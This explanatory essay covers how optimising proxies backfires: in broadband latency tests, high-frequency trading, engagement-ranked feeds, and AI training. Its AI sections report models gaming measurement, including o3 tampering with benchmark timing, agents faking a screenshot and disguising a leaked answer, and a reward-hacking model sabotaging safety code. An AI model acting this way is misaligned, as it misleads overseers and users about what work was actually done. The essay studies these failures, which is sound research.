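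A newer design, L4S (Low Latency, Low Loss, Scalable Throughput), changes the sender as well as the queue. The network marks packets to signal congestion instead of discarding them. Marking does no damage, so the network can do it often. Livingood (2026), in *ISP Dual Queue Networking Deployment Observations*, calculates that on a 1-gigabit-per-second link with a 50-millisecond round trip, a sender using today's most common method receives a congestion signal about every 1.6 seconds. An L4S sender receives one every 12.5 milliseconds and can correct its speed before a queue builds up. L4S traffic has its own queue because older senders would fill a shared one.

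Comcast had this system running in more than ten million homes by January 2026. Livingood, who works there, reports that ordinary queue management had already cut the delay for the slowest 1 per cent of packets on busy downloads from about 65 milliseconds to about 33, and that the low-latency queue cut it to about 18. The delay on an idle Comcast line is 13 to 17 milliseconds, so little of the delay caused by load remains. Nafshi (2026) reports in *Dual Queue Low Latency Networking Update* that by March 2026 those homes contained about 360 million devices and cloud gaming made the most use of the new queue.

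Other evidence supports the same conclusion but is thinner. *L4S with Apple devices* (Cheshire, 2025), a demonstration by an Apple engineer, reports single test runs on one Comcast line. Switching L4S on reduced the delay under load from 51 to 23 milliseconds for uploads and from 32 to 23 for downloads. The idle delay on the same line was about 26 milliseconds, higher than the delay under load with L4S on, which suggests how noisy single runs are. ISPreview's *Vodafone and Nokia Trial Lag Busting L4S Tech* (2025) reports a 94 per cent reduction in delay during gaming and video calls, in the companies' first trial on a live home fibre line.

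L4S helps only if the congestion is where the new queue is. For *Extending Low Latency Service Across the Internet*, Singh, Sarpkaya and colleagues (2026) built a test network with a low-latency queue on the receiver's home link, then added a second bottleneck with an ordinary queue further upstream. With only the home bottleneck, an L4S connection got 54 megabits a second and about 1 millisecond of queueing delay. An upstream bottleneck cut its speed to between 10 and 28 megabits a second, depending on the location, and added more than 13 milliseconds of delay. Congestion at the sender's end was the worst case, and a simulated video call had poor quality for most of that experiment. How often this matters in practice is less certain. Singh and colleagues cite one study that found lasting congestion on only a few of the links between networks, though these carried a lot of traffic.

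The Comcast results suggest that most of the delay could be removed without reducing throughput, although engineers once assumed they had to choose between high throughput and low delay. L4S also gives application developers little reason to cheat. Livingood explains that an application in the low-latency queue gets no extra capacity, and in exchange for the shorter wait it must slow down promptly when the network signals it to.

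### What speed tests and labels leave out

A speed test must run long enough to fill a link before it can measure how the link behaves when full. Gettys and Nichols observed that filling a buffer could take ten seconds, longer than most consumer tests lasted. Several popular tests have since started reporting delay under load, but each calculates it differently.

Averages also hide variation. Ray, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing the Impact of Active Queue Management on Speed Test Measurements*, ran a widely used speed test on a laboratory network, with several kinds of queue management and with none. With no other traffic, the choice of queue made little difference. When another transfer competed with the test, results fell and varied widely. At a limit of 900 megabits a second with FQ-CoDel, the standard deviation was 138 megabits a second, compared with 1.5 on a quiet network.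 FQ-CoDel divides a link fairly, so a test running beside a large download gets only its own share. A customer could mistake the lower result for a fault when the queue is working as intended. Ray and colleagues add that some tests discard outliers, which are often the glitches people notice during a call.

A faster connection can make the fault harder to find. It drains the same buffer sooner, so the call freezes for one second instead of five, and the problem ends before anyone can investigate. Paasch and colleagues argue that customers end up paying for an upgrade that doesn't fix the cause.

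Their own test measures *round trips per minute*, or RPM, on a busy line, calculated as 60,000 divided by the round-trip time in milliseconds. Comcast's unmanaged modems, at 250 milliseconds, score 240 RPM, which the draft classes as poor. A round trip of 30 milliseconds scores 2,000, which is good, and only scores above 6,000 are excellent. Higher numbers are better, as with megabits, and the designers hope this will help the measure catch on with buyers.

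RPM will be a proxy too. Cheshire, who co-wrote the test, told a standards meeting in *Responsiveness under Working Conditions* (2025) that vendors "are likely to tune their products to score well". If a test measured delay with the packets that engineers use to check connections, a vendor could move those packets to the front of the queue and raise its score without helping anyone. The RPM test uses ordinary web traffic, so that a trick that speeds up the test should speed up real browsing too. Cheshire also asked makers of video-calling software which delays mattered to them, and proposed that if none replied, the test should report the tenth-worst of 1,000 measurements. An average would let a vendor ignore the occasional long delays that break up a call.

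American broadband labels include latency as well as speed, but these two figures miss many problems. The federal communications regulator's order *Empowering Broadband Consumers Through Transparency* (FCC, 2026) still requires providers to state typical speeds and typical latency, and their telephone sales staff must mention both. A line can have low typical latency and still become unusable during an upload. *Toward a Theory of Harms in the Internet Ecosystem* (Clark and claffy, 2019) lists harms to availability, to the integrity of communications, and to privacy. Most of these would not show up in either figure. Researchers planning 6G mobile networks have proposed social indicators for some of the same values.

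### The race for microseconds

On most stock exchanges, a computer keeps a list of offers to buy and sell and processes messages one at a time, in the order they arrive, so whoever is fastest gets the trade. Investors mainly want to trade at a fair price and a low cost. Speed helps with that up to a point, since a firm that can update its prices quickly can offer better ones. In 2010 Spread Networks spent about $300 million on a straighter cable between Chicago and New York, which cut the round trip from 16 milliseconds to 13, but microwave links were soon faster.

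*The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015) models this race. One trading firm offers to buy a share slightly below its value and to sell it slightly above. An investor who accepts either offer pays the difference between the price and the value, h. When public news changes the value by J, an amount larger than h, the firm tries to cancel its outdated offer before rivals can trade against it, which traders call *sniping*. If N firms, including the one that posted the offer, are equally fast, that firm cancels in time only once in N times on average.

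Suppose that four investors trade for every such piece of news. The firm that posts offers earns 4h from them and loses J − h whenever it loses the race. A firm that snipes gains J − h whenever it wins. Firms will change roles until both pay equally well:

4h − (N − 1)/N × (J − h) = 1/N × (J − h)

This simplifies to 4h = J − h. If the news changes the value by 5 cents, each investor pays 1 cent and the winner of the race gets 4. The number of firms cancels out and their speed was never in the equation, so if all the firms halve their reaction time, investors pay exactly as much as before. But a firm that stays slow while the others speed up will never win, so each firm has to keep spending. In the full model, firms enter until their combined spending on speed equals the prize.

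Budish, Cramton and Shim tested this on two products that follow the same index of American shares, a futures contract in Chicago and a fund in New York. The two prices move almost together over periods of minutes, but in 2011 their correlation was only about 0.1 over 10 milliseconds and about 0.01 over 1 millisecond, so a fast trader could see one price move and trade the other product before its price followed. As traders became more than ten times faster, the median duration of a gap between the prices fell from 97 milliseconds in 2005 to 7 milliseconds in 2011, but the median profit available to the fastest trader from each gap hardly changed.

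The proposed remedy is the *frequent batch auction*. The exchange collects orders for, say, a tenth of a second and then matches them all at one price. A firm that is 100 microseconds faster than its rivals benefits from its speed only if news arrives in the last 100 microseconds of the interval, which happens one time in a thousand. Otherwise the rivals' orders join the same auction and compete on price.

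The best estimate of the cost comes from *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (2022), by Matteo Aquilina, Budish and Peter O'Neill. Ordinary market data show only the winner of a race. The researchers could also identify the losers because they had the messages traders sent to the London Stock Exchange over 43 trading days in 2015, including failed attempts to trade or cancel. Races to trade a large company's shares happened about once a minute and most often lasted 5 to 10 microseconds. Races made up about a fifth of all trading by value, and six firms accounted for more than 80 per cent of the wins and losses.

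The average race was worth only about half of the smallest allowed price step. Together, the races cost traders about 0.005 per cent of the value traded, or $50 on every $1 million. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill estimate that eliminating the races would reduce the cost of trading by 17 per cent, and that races in the world's stock markets are worth about $5 billion a year. The worldwide figure is much less certain than the London estimate because it extends nine weeks of British data to exchanges with different rules.

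### Whether fast trading helps investors

There is good evidence that computerised trading made shares cheaper to trade. In 2003 the New York Stock Exchange began to publish its best prices automatically, starting with some shares and adding others later. Terrence Hendershott, Charles Jones and Albert Menkveld found that computerised trading increased as each group of shares joined, and that the gap between buying and selling prices narrowed for large companies. Jonathan Brogaard and colleagues reported in 2015 on an upgrade at the Stockholm exchange that let traders pay for a faster connection. The firms that bought it were mainly those that post offers, and they used the extra speed to update outdated offers before other traders could exploit them. Trading became cheaper after the upgrade.

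Other evidence suggests that the fastest connections do harm. Rain disrupts the microwave links between Chicago and New York, and traders who depend on them lose their lead until the rain stops. Andriy Shkilko and Konstantin Sokolov found in 2020 that trading costs fell during these interruptions. Since the weather has no obvious link with share prices, the interruptions are close to a randomised experiment in slowing the fastest firms.

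Attempts to slow trading have had less clear results. In 2015 the Canadian exchange TSX Alpha began to delay incoming orders by a random 1 to 3 milliseconds, but exempted certain orders that posted new offers. The delay let firms with offers on Alpha see trades elsewhere and withdraw their offers before a large order arrived. Haoming Chen and colleagues concluded that this helped those firms but made trading more expensive across the Canadian market. A Bank of Canada study found no effect on market-wide costs. Alpha changed its fees at the same time, so either result is hard to attribute to the delay. The American exchange IEX instead delays both incoming and outgoing messages by 350 microseconds.

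There is even less evidence on batch auctions. The Taiwan Stock Exchange matched orders in batches every few seconds for years, but changed to continuous trading in March 2020. Its interval was about fifty times as long as the tenth of a second that Budish, Cramton and Shim suggested, so it provides little evidence about their proposal. Exchanges earn money by selling fast data and space close to their computers, so few of them have a reason to end the race for speed.

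Speed in trading looks like a proxy that was useful and then lost much of its value. Going from seconds to milliseconds seems to have made trading cheaper, while going from milliseconds to microseconds mostly decided which firm won. That resembles overoptimisation, but the studies cover different markets and years, and none follows one market through the whole change. The losses can also be explained without a mistaken measure, because every trading firm knows exactly what it wants and gets it by being first. The flaw is in a rule that makes speed decide the outcome, and an economist could reasonably call the result a wasteful contest without invoking Goodhart's law.

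### Ranking a feed by engagement

A social media company cannot ask users about every post, so it predicts which posts they will like, share or reply to and puts those at the top. Engagement is an imperfect proxy for how much people value what they see, because people also reply to posts that annoy them.

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2025), by Smitha Milli and colleagues, compared Twitter's engagement ranking with a chronological feed. In February 2023, about 800 American users of Twitter (now X) installed a browser extension that collected roughly the first ten tweets the ranking had chosen for them and the ten most recent tweets from accounts they followed. The users then answered questions about the tweets, including whether they wanted to see tweets like these, what emotions the author expressed, and how the tweet made them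 feel about people on the other side of politics.

Among political tweets, 62 per cent of those selected by the engagement ranking expressed anger, compared with 52 per cent of the most recent ones. Hostility towards the other side appeared in 46 per cent of the selected tweets and 38 per cent of the most recent. Users said the selected political tweets left them with a worse opinion of their political opponents. Across all subjects, users slightly preferred the selected tweets, but they did not prefer the selected political ones.

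Selecting political tweets for engagement increased anger without giving users more of what they said they wanted. This is consistent with a Goodhart effect that arises from selection alone. Across the whole feed, selecting for engagement still did some good. The study compared a ranking with no ranking and did not vary how strongly Twitter selected for engagement, so it cannot show whether satisfaction first rose and then fell as selection grew stronger. It also did not track tweet authors, who may write angrier tweets once they learn what spreads.

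Milli and colleagues also sorted the same tweets by users' stated preferences. This reduced anger and hostility, but it may also have shown users more tweets from their own side. Stated preferences are also a proxy, and some users probably claim more refined tastes than they have.

Longer experiments have given mixed results. During the 2020 American election, Andrew Guess and colleagues replaced the usual ranking on Facebook and Instagram with the newest posts first for tens of thousands of users for three months. People spent much less time on both platforms. They saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources, but fewer uncivil posts on Facebook. Their political attitudes did not measurably change. Removing engagement ranking made the feeds worse in some respects, but it is a poor test of what a better ranking could do.

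In a similar experiment on X in 2023, Germain Gauthier and colleagues randomly assigned about 5,000 American users to the ranked or chronological feed for seven weeks. *The Political Effects of X's Feed Algorithm* (2026) reports that users who switched to the ranked feed became more active and moved towards conservative positions on several issues, but those who switched away from it did not move back. The ranked feed had led users to follow conservative activists, and users kept following those accounts after the ranking was off. Neither switch changed how strongly people disliked the other party. If this pattern is common, a study that only turns a ranking off will miss effects it has already had.

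Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues changed the ranking of posts on X without the company's cooperation, in an experiment published in *Science* in November 2025. During the 2024 presidential campaign, 1,256 users installed a browser extension that used a language model to identify posts expressing hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic acts. The extension moved these posts down the feed for some users and up for others. After ten days, feelings towards the other party were about 2 points warmer on a 100-point scale when the posts were moved down, and about 2 points colder when they were moved up. The change is small, but the researchers compare it with about three years of the long-term trend in the United States. It shows that the order of a feed can affect how people feel about each other, which a count of clicks and replies does not record. But some users may want to read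 angry posts about politics, and for them a calmer feed trades their own wishes against other people's interests rather than correcting a faulty measure.

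## What happens when AI systems are optimised against a proxy?

The evidence on overoptimisation is much better for AI training than for social media feeds or share trading, because AI researchers can increase the optimisation pressure on a model step by step and record what happens. Outsiders can rarely vary how hard a social media platform optimises its feed.

### The rise and fall of the true score

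To find out when optimisation starts to do harm, a researcher needs the true score at every stage, and getting it from people would take an enormous number of judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), working at OpenAI, replaced the people with a reward model and treated its scores as the truth. This *gold* model had 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network). They used it to label 100,000 pairs of chatbot answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as preferred, and trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of the pairs. Each smaller model was a proxy for the gold model, just as an ordinary reward model is a proxy for people's judgements.

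The researchers then optimised a chatbot of the GPT-3 generation against each proxy, using either best-of-N sampling or reinforcement learning. The proxy's score kept rising, but the gold score rose at first and then fell.

They fitted a simple curve to each method. If d is the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the original one, the gain in the gold score is:

- for best-of-N, d × (α − β × d)
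- for reinforcement learning, d × (α − β × ln d)

α sets how steeply the gold score climbs, and β sets how strongly the curve bends downwards. With best-of-N, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls back to its starting value at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. With reinforcement learning, it falls back to its starting value at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of the peak.

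The KL divergence of best-of-N sampling is ln N − (N − 1)/N, so the formula also gives the gain for any number of answers. With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the results are:

| Answers sampled per prompt | KL divergence | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 4 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 16 | 0 |

The decline is slow because each doubling of N adds only about 0.7 to the KL divergence. In this example, a developer who samples 1,000 answers has sampled about 850 too many and loses about 5 per cent of the best possible gain.

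Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using samples of up to 1,000 answers, then tested it on samples of up to 60,000, and its predictions held. The reinforcement learning formula can't be right near the starting point, where it implies an infinite slope, but it fits the rest of the curve.

Larger proxy reward models reached higher peak gold scores. Reward models of every size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Training on four times as many comparisons helped, but training on the same comparisons four times did not. A larger chatbot gained less from optimisation, perhaps because it started out better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence as a smaller one's. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-N for the same gain, so KL divergence is a poor way to compare how hard different methods optimise.

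Regressional effects from normally distributed noise only slow the gold score's rise, so they cannot explain its later fall. Gao and colleagues suggest that α reflects the regressional loss, because the gold score climbs less steeply than the proxy even before it starts to fall. They conclude that explaining the fall requires either a different distribution of errors or another of the four types of failure.

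The gold model is only a proxy for people, so the experiment measures how far one model's scores diverge from another's. The gold model also gave perfectly consistent labels, which people do not. With human judgement, the curve would probably have the same general shape, but its peak may be in a different place.

### More comparisons and better judges

Gao and colleagues could not find a clean rule for how much it helps to train a proxy on more comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, looked for one using a gold model of 70 billion parameters and 8,192 answers to each test prompt. They trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and recorded the highest gold score each proxy reached at any N. The peak gain closely followed a + b × √(ln C), where C is the number of comparisons and a and b are constants.

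√(ln C) grows very slowly. Increasing the number of comparisons 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, raises it by only 40 per cent. For the smallest proxies, a formula using ln C without the square root fitted almost equally well, so the exact form is less certain than the slow growth. Formulas in which the gain rose in proportion to C, or to its square root, fitted much worse.

Aouad and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which the quality of possible answers is normally distributed. A set of C comparisons covers at most 2C different answers and contains no information about the rest. If a share p of the answers suits a given prompt, a policy can do no better than choose the best of about 2pC answers. With 300,000 comparisons and a p of one in a thousand, it can choose from about 600 answers, which limits the gain to about 3.6 standard deviations under the √(2 ln N) rule for best-of-N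 sampling. Ten times as many comparisons would raise the limit only to 4.2.

The pattern held when Aouad and colleagues made the labels inconsistent, so that about a third differed from the gold model's ranking. But they tested it only by selecting or reweighting answers that a fixed model had already written, without training a policy or using human labels.

Developers can also make a mistake by choosing the reward model that agrees most often with people on a fixed test, though it is the natural choice, according to Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*. They trained language models to judge pairs of short stories. Some judges gave only a verdict, while others wrote out their reasoning first. The gold model was a larger judge that had learned to predict which of two stories on Reddit had received more votes, and it was right 79 per cent of the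 time.

On the fixed test, the reasoning judges agreed with the gold model more often than the verdict-only judges did at every size. Raychev and colleagues then used the judges to train a story-writing model. The model wrote two new stories for each prompt, a judge picked one, and training made stories like the winner more likely. In seven of eight matched comparisons, the gold model rated the writer trained with the verdict-only judge higher. Training with a reasoning judge that had 79.2 per cent accuracy also produced a better writer than training with a later version of the same judge that had 82.3 per cent.

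The writers' ratings also fell after their peak, by an average of 130 points with reasoning judges and 60 points with verdict-only judges. The ratings use the Elo system from chess, where a 130-point lead usually means winning about 68 per cent of the time. With a reasoning judge, the largest writer peaked at about training step 130, and a writer half its size peaked at about step 320. Gao and colleagues had found that size had almost no effect on when the peak came. The two experiments used different training methods, so both results could be right.

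The comparison between judges may be unreliable because the gold model was itself a verdict-only judge from the same family and may simply share the biases of the other verdict-only judges. When Raychev and colleagues used a different, much larger model to compare the best stories from each side, it chose those from verdict-only training in 42 of 80 cases, close to chance.

The ratings did not reveal how repetitive the stories were. In one of the verdict-only runs, 94 per cent of the stories written at the peak began with the same line. The judge saw two stories at a time and could not penalise repetition across prompts, so training did not reward variety.

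Overoptimisation can also happen without a separate reward model. Some methods train a policy directly on people's comparisons, and *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* reports that these methods can overoptimise before finishing one pass through the data.

### Checking code by reading it or by running it

The experiments with gold models use another model's score as the truth, but researchers can test a computer program directly by running it. Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, set 60 small puzzles, each with a hidden four-step program built from six arithmetic operations. A candidate program's true score was the share of eight examples on which it gave the right output. A simple checker, trained on 1,000 scored programs for each puzzle, predicted this score without running the program. Its only inputs were the program's length and which operations it contained,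 singly or in neighbouring pairs.

A program picked at random scored 0.079. Picking the best of N programs by running them raised the average true score steadily, to 0.83 at N = 2,048. When the learned checker was used to pick instead, the true score peaked near N = 512 and fell to 0.10 by N = 2,048, while the checker's own score kept rising.

| Programs sampled | True score with the learned checker, as a share of the score from running the code |
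|---|---|
| 1 | 100 per cent |
| 16 | 64 per cent |
| 128 | 40 per cent |
| 512 | 31 per cent |
| 2,048 | 13 per cent |

Reddy M and Karmakar call this a collapse, but 0.10 is still slightly better than a random pick. Searching harder lost earlier gains and left almost no benefit from the search, which is less bad than the strong version of Goodhart's law predicts.

Their larger follow-up did not reproduce the fall. It used ten operations, about 10 billion possible programs and 120 puzzles, and the researchers wrote down their predictions beforehand. With a weak checker, the true score was 0.191 at N = 256 and 0.184 at N = 4,096, but the difference could easily be chance. With a stronger checker, the true score rose from 0.056 to 0.357 and was still rising at N = 4,096, where it was 59 per cent of the score achieved by running the code. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* cites work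 that calls a rise followed by a fall inevitable for a broad class of best-of-N methods. The follow-up's results fit better with the view that the outcome depends on the checker's errors and on how far the search goes.

Reddy M and Karmakar also asked two Claude models to judge Python programs without running them. With the weaker judge, the chosen program achieved 84 per cent of the best available score when there were 2 samples to choose from, and 73 per cent when there were 32. With the stronger judge, the decline was small enough to be chance. On 13 per cent of the problems where samples differed in quality, at least one ordinary sample, not written to deceive, got 0.8 or more from the weaker judge but 0.2 or less from the tests.

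Training did more damage than selection. In another experiment, the researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for 400 steps to write Python, using a fixed learned checker as the reward. The average score the checker gave rose from 0.44 to 0.62. But the score from running the tests peaked at 0.617 and ended at 0.063, by which time the model was writing useless fragments of about 17 tokens (words or pieces of words).

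A comparison run that used the test results themselves as the reward ended at 0.460, compared with 0.063 for the first run. But it also ended well below its own best of 0.687, so some of the first run's fall may have come from unstable training or from picking the luckiest stretch as the peak. There was only one run of each kind, but the gap between their final scores is too large to dismiss.

### A reward for sounding like a lawyer

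A reward can also leave out the goal entirely. Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on yes-or-no legal questions. The reward counted citations, legal jargon and words, and gave no credit for answering, correctly or not. On 320 test questions, accuracy fell from 50 per cent to 7.2 per cent.

Most of this fall came from missing answers. The model answered 90 per cent of the questions in the required format before training and 11 per cent afterwards. It got about 66 per cent of the 35 or so questions it still answered right, compared with 56 per cent of those it answered before training. But on a separate set of 84 questions it answered only five and got one right, so neither result reliably measures its remaining skill. The model also had little skill to lose, because its accuracy before training was at the level of guessing.

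Sahoo and Shenk suggest that the model may have learned to avoid committing to an answer, and they prove that this is an optimal response to a reward that does not penalise it. A simpler explanation is that the answer, which had to come last, got cut off. Responses were limited to 256 tokens, but the reward kept rising with length up to about 308 words, which is more than fits, and average length grew until it reached the limit. Sahoo and Shenk acknowledge that they cannot separate the two explanations. Running the trained model with a higher limit would help.

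The second explanation is a simple case of displacement. The reward increased when the model filled its fixed token budget with long, lawyerly text, but not when it included the one line that mattered to the user. The experiment is weak evidence about commercial systems, because few developers would use a reward that ignores whether the answer is right. It is more useful as a warning about checks based only on appearance. Every case name the researchers extracted from the trained model's responses on the smaller test set looked properly formed, so only a search of a legal database could show whether the cases exist.

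### Agents that beat the clock or the tests

Running the code is a much better measure than reading it, but an AI agent that can edit files may be able to change the measurement too. METR, an American nonprofit that tests whether AI systems could pose catastrophic risks, found this in 2025 when it examined early versions of OpenAI's o3 model (OpenAI, 2025, *o3 and o4-mini System Card*). One of METR's tasks asks an agent to speed up a program for a graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that runs most AI. In 5 of 24 attempts, o3 successfully tampered with the scoring, for example by altering the timing to record almost no time, so the program appeared extremely fast without any real improvement. Across all METR's tasks, about 1 per cent of o3's attempts involved reward hacking.

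In its *Progress Report* (2025), METR says that the models' written reasoning showed awareness that users would not want this behaviour, and that the models did it anyway. METR takes this as evidence that the result was more than a misunderstanding.

*Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results*, a small independent replication by a software engineer on a short AI safety course, tested how much the instructions matter. It used a related task in which o3 had to speed up the training of a model without changing the result. A separate language model read the records and classed all ten attempts as cheating. Explicitly forbidding o3 to copy the finished model made no difference. A warning that cheating would lead to disqualification cut the number to three in ten. Rewriting the task as a casual request from a colleague, without the warning, brought the cheating back. With only ten attempts,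 three cases of cheating are compatible with a true rate of anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent. Still, it is hard to explain o3's cheating despite the explicit ban as confusion about the task.

False speed-ups have also misled developers. In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced a system that wrote GPU programs, and claimed that these programs ran 10 to 100 times faster than standard versions. Outside programmers soon found that some of the gains were false and that one celebrated program was slower than the standard version. Sakana withdrew the claims and explained that its system had exploited a flaw in the evaluation code to skip the check for correct results.

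Xiaoya Li and colleagues met a similar problem later that year. They trained a model to write fast GPU programs for 250 tasks, and about a third of its early solutions exploited a gap in how the benchmark measured time. When they corrected the measurement, the average speed-up fell from about 18-fold to about 3-fold. Optimising for measured speed had produced both faster programs and false readings.

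It is usually hard to tell from a passing score whether an agent has cheated. In October 2025, Ziqian Zhong, Aditi Raghunathan and Nicholas Carlini addressed this with ImpossibleBench, a set of programming tasks whose tests contradict the written instructions. An agent that follows the instructions must fail, so every pass is a sign that it followed the tests instead. GPT-5, then OpenAI's leading model, passed 76 per cent of the tasks in one version based on real software projects. Stricter instructions reduced the pass rate in some settings, and hiding the tests reduced it to almost zero.

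The 76 per cent figure shows how a model behaves when honest success is impossible, not how often it cheats in ordinary work, where an honest solution usually exists. The model may also have passed some tests because it took them to be a more reliable statement of what the user wanted.

Tests can mislead even when an AI system does not cheat. In 2025, METR ran an agent on a few real software tasks and found that its code often passed every test but very rarely passed human review. The tests were a poor proxy from the start because they did not cover everything a reviewer looks for.

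### How often agents cheat

METR repeated its work on a larger scale in early 2026, with access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that agents facing hard tasks "routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions" to finish them or appear to. On the longest tasks, at least 16 per cent of the runs that looked successful involved cheating. A newsletter article, *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, reports the same figure.

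The article describes some of the 44 incidents that METR documented. One agent made a fake screenshot of a web application and presented it as proof that the work was done. Another accidentally saw the correct answer to an estimation problem, then widened its stated uncertainty range so that the result would not look suspiciously precise. These cases involve concealment as well as a high score, so a developer who checks only final results would probably miss them.

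METR's two cheating figures, 1 per cent in 2025 and 16 per cent in 2026, have different denominators, so comparing them does not show how much cheating changed over the year. The 2025 figure is a share of all attempts by one model, while the 2026 figure is a share of apparent successes on the longest tasks. If 100 attempts at a long task produce 25 apparent successes, 4 of which involved cheating, those 4 are 16 per cent of apparent successes but 4 per cent of attempts.

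Difficulty alone can also raise the share of successes that come from cheating. Suppose an agent cheats successfully in 3 of every 100 attempts at any task. If it solves an easy task honestly in 60, cheating accounts for about 5 per cent of its successes. If it solves a hard task honestly in only 15, cheating accounts for about 17 per cent, even though the agent is no more inclined to cheat. This share is what matters to someone who has to rely on the result, and it is likely to be highest on the tasks that are hardest to check by hand.

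### From cheating to other bad behaviour

A model that learns to cheat on programming tasks may also start to misbehave in other ways. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported an experiment in which they gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it with reinforcement learning on tasks from Anthropic's own training where those methods worked. At about the point where the model began to cheat regularly, it also got worse on every test of unrelated bad behaviour. For example, when researchers asked it to work on the code of a safety project, it tried to sabotage the project in 12 per cent of cases, although nobody had trained it to do so.

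The researchers then applied ordinary safety training based on conversations. The model's answers in similar conversations became acceptable, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent. A developer who tested only conversations would have thought the problem was solved.

In one variation, the training instructions said that cheating was acceptable. The model still learned to cheat just as well, but its other bad behaviour fell by 75 to 90 per cent. This suggests that cheating spread to other behaviour because the model was doing it without permission. It seems to have learned to behave like a rule-breaker, and it carried this over to other situations.

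The researchers supplied the cheating methods and chose tasks where those methods worked, so the experiment does not show how often ordinary training has this effect. Some independent support comes from Mia Taylor and colleagues, who earlier in 2025 trained models on examples of low-stakes reward hacking. The models then exploited scoring rules in new settings, and some also showed harmful behaviour unrelated to scores. In its 2026 study, however, METR looked for signs of the worst outcome, an agent taking egregious steps to gain long-term power, and knew of no case outside artificial scenarios.

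### Tasks that a program can check

If AI systems improve mainly on tasks that developers can score accurately, their abilities should become uneven. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argued in November 2026 that this is happening, and that the gap in performance between tasks with verifiable answers and open-ended tasks is growing.

METR's 2026 findings are evidence of such a gap. When progress was easy to verify, as in rewriting a program or finding security flaws, agents completed projects that would take human experts days or weeks. They did much worse on tasks that required strategic judgement, stealth or predicting an opponent's moves. Cheating is unlikely to explain the strong results, because an agent that cheats in 16 per cent of its apparent successes still succeeds honestly in most of the others. Reddy M and Karmakar give a reason to expect this pattern. Developers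 can sample, select and train as hard as they like against a sound check, but they gain less and less from the same effort when they rely on a learned judge.

Showing that the gap is growing is harder, because METR's description covers only one period. Measuring a trend would require scoring the same open-ended tasks in the same way over several years. Human raters or AI judges usually score such tasks, and their scores may hide a lack of progress if they reward length or polish, or hide real progress if they cannot recognise better work.

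A single job can also involve both kinds of task. Passing a set of tests is verifiable, but writing code that a colleague would accept is partly a matter of judgement, and METR's reviewers rejected most of the code that passed. Progress on the verifiable part of a job can therefore overstate progress on the whole job. Training can also improve performance on open-ended tasks. In the story-writing experiment, larger judges generally trained better writers by the gold model's ratings, even when the judge was bigger than the writer. However, the gold model also gave high ratings to a writer that opened nearly every story with the same line.

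## Can better measures protect what one measure leaves out?

A count of repeated opening lines would have exposed the story-writing model that began 94 per cent of its stories in the same way. A natural response is to add a measure or build a better one. Manheim set out ways to do this in a 2023 version of the earlier paper on metrics, with examples mostly from schools, universities and business. The paper explains what each method should prevent, but it reports no experiments to show how well the methods work.

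### Starting from the goal

Manheim advises designers to decide what they want before looking at the data they have, because what is easy to count is rarely what matters most. In 2005 the physicist J. E. Hirsch proposed the h-index to capture "scientific output", which Manheim considers too vague a goal for any measure to represent. A researcher who has 20 papers with at least 20 citations each has an h-index of 20. Anyone could calculate it from an existing database, and universities now use it to decide on jobs and promotions, but it gives little credit for a dataset or program that many others use.

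If the people in charge want different things, they have to talk and compromise before they design a measure. That takes so much time that it makes sense only for important measures, but a measure built on incompatible goals is often worse than none.

Designers also need to understand what causes what. Suppose a teacher notices that pupils who ask questions learn more, and starts giving marks for asking them. Pupils will ask more questions, including some that waste the class's time. If the teacher had asked why questions and learning go together, she might have realised that curiosity leads pupils both to ask more and to learn more. Thinking about causes in this way guards against causal failure, but it takes effort and knowledge of the subject, and it may show that none of the available measures is worth rewarding.

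Before adopting a measure, designers can also try to cheat it themselves, which Manheim calls *pre-gaming*. An engineer trying to raise a broadband speed score without improving the service would soon think of sending test traffic over the best link. But designers may go too far and write a rule against every trick they find. A school that counts teachers' classroom hours discourages them from preparing lessons. If it also prescribes hours for preparation and for meetings with colleagues, teachers can no longer decide which of these would help their pupils most.

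### Using several measures

If a school's score is half reading and half arithmetic, then science, art and sport count for nothing. Manheim argues that even a crude measure of something the score leaves out, such as hours of art lessons, reduces the pressure to cut it. In the broadband example, giving reliability only a third as much weight as speed raised the value of the service from 10 to 12.6.

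Averaging several measures can also cancel out some of their errors, as long as the errors are unrelated. Suppose the error in a speed test varies as much as the true quality of the lines. One test then has a correlation of 0.71 with true quality, and the average of four tests has a correlation of 0.89. But if half the variation in the errors has a shared cause, such as running every test at a quiet hour, the correlation for four tests is only 0.78, and more tests can't raise it above 0.82. Deliberate cheating works like a shared error. Testing pupils in more subjects doesn't stop those who can copy the answers in all of them, and it takes up more class time.

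Each new measure also needs its own protection against gaming, and people with many targets may not know which to work on. Combining the measures into one score makes comparison easier but can hide the facts that matter. Imagine two schools with 100 pupils each:

| | Poorer pupils who pass | Richer pupils who pass | All pupils who pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| School A | 54 of 90 (60 per cent) | 9 of 10 (90 per cent) | 63 per cent |
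| School B | 5 of 10 (50 per cent) | 72 of 90 (80 per cent) | 77 per cent |
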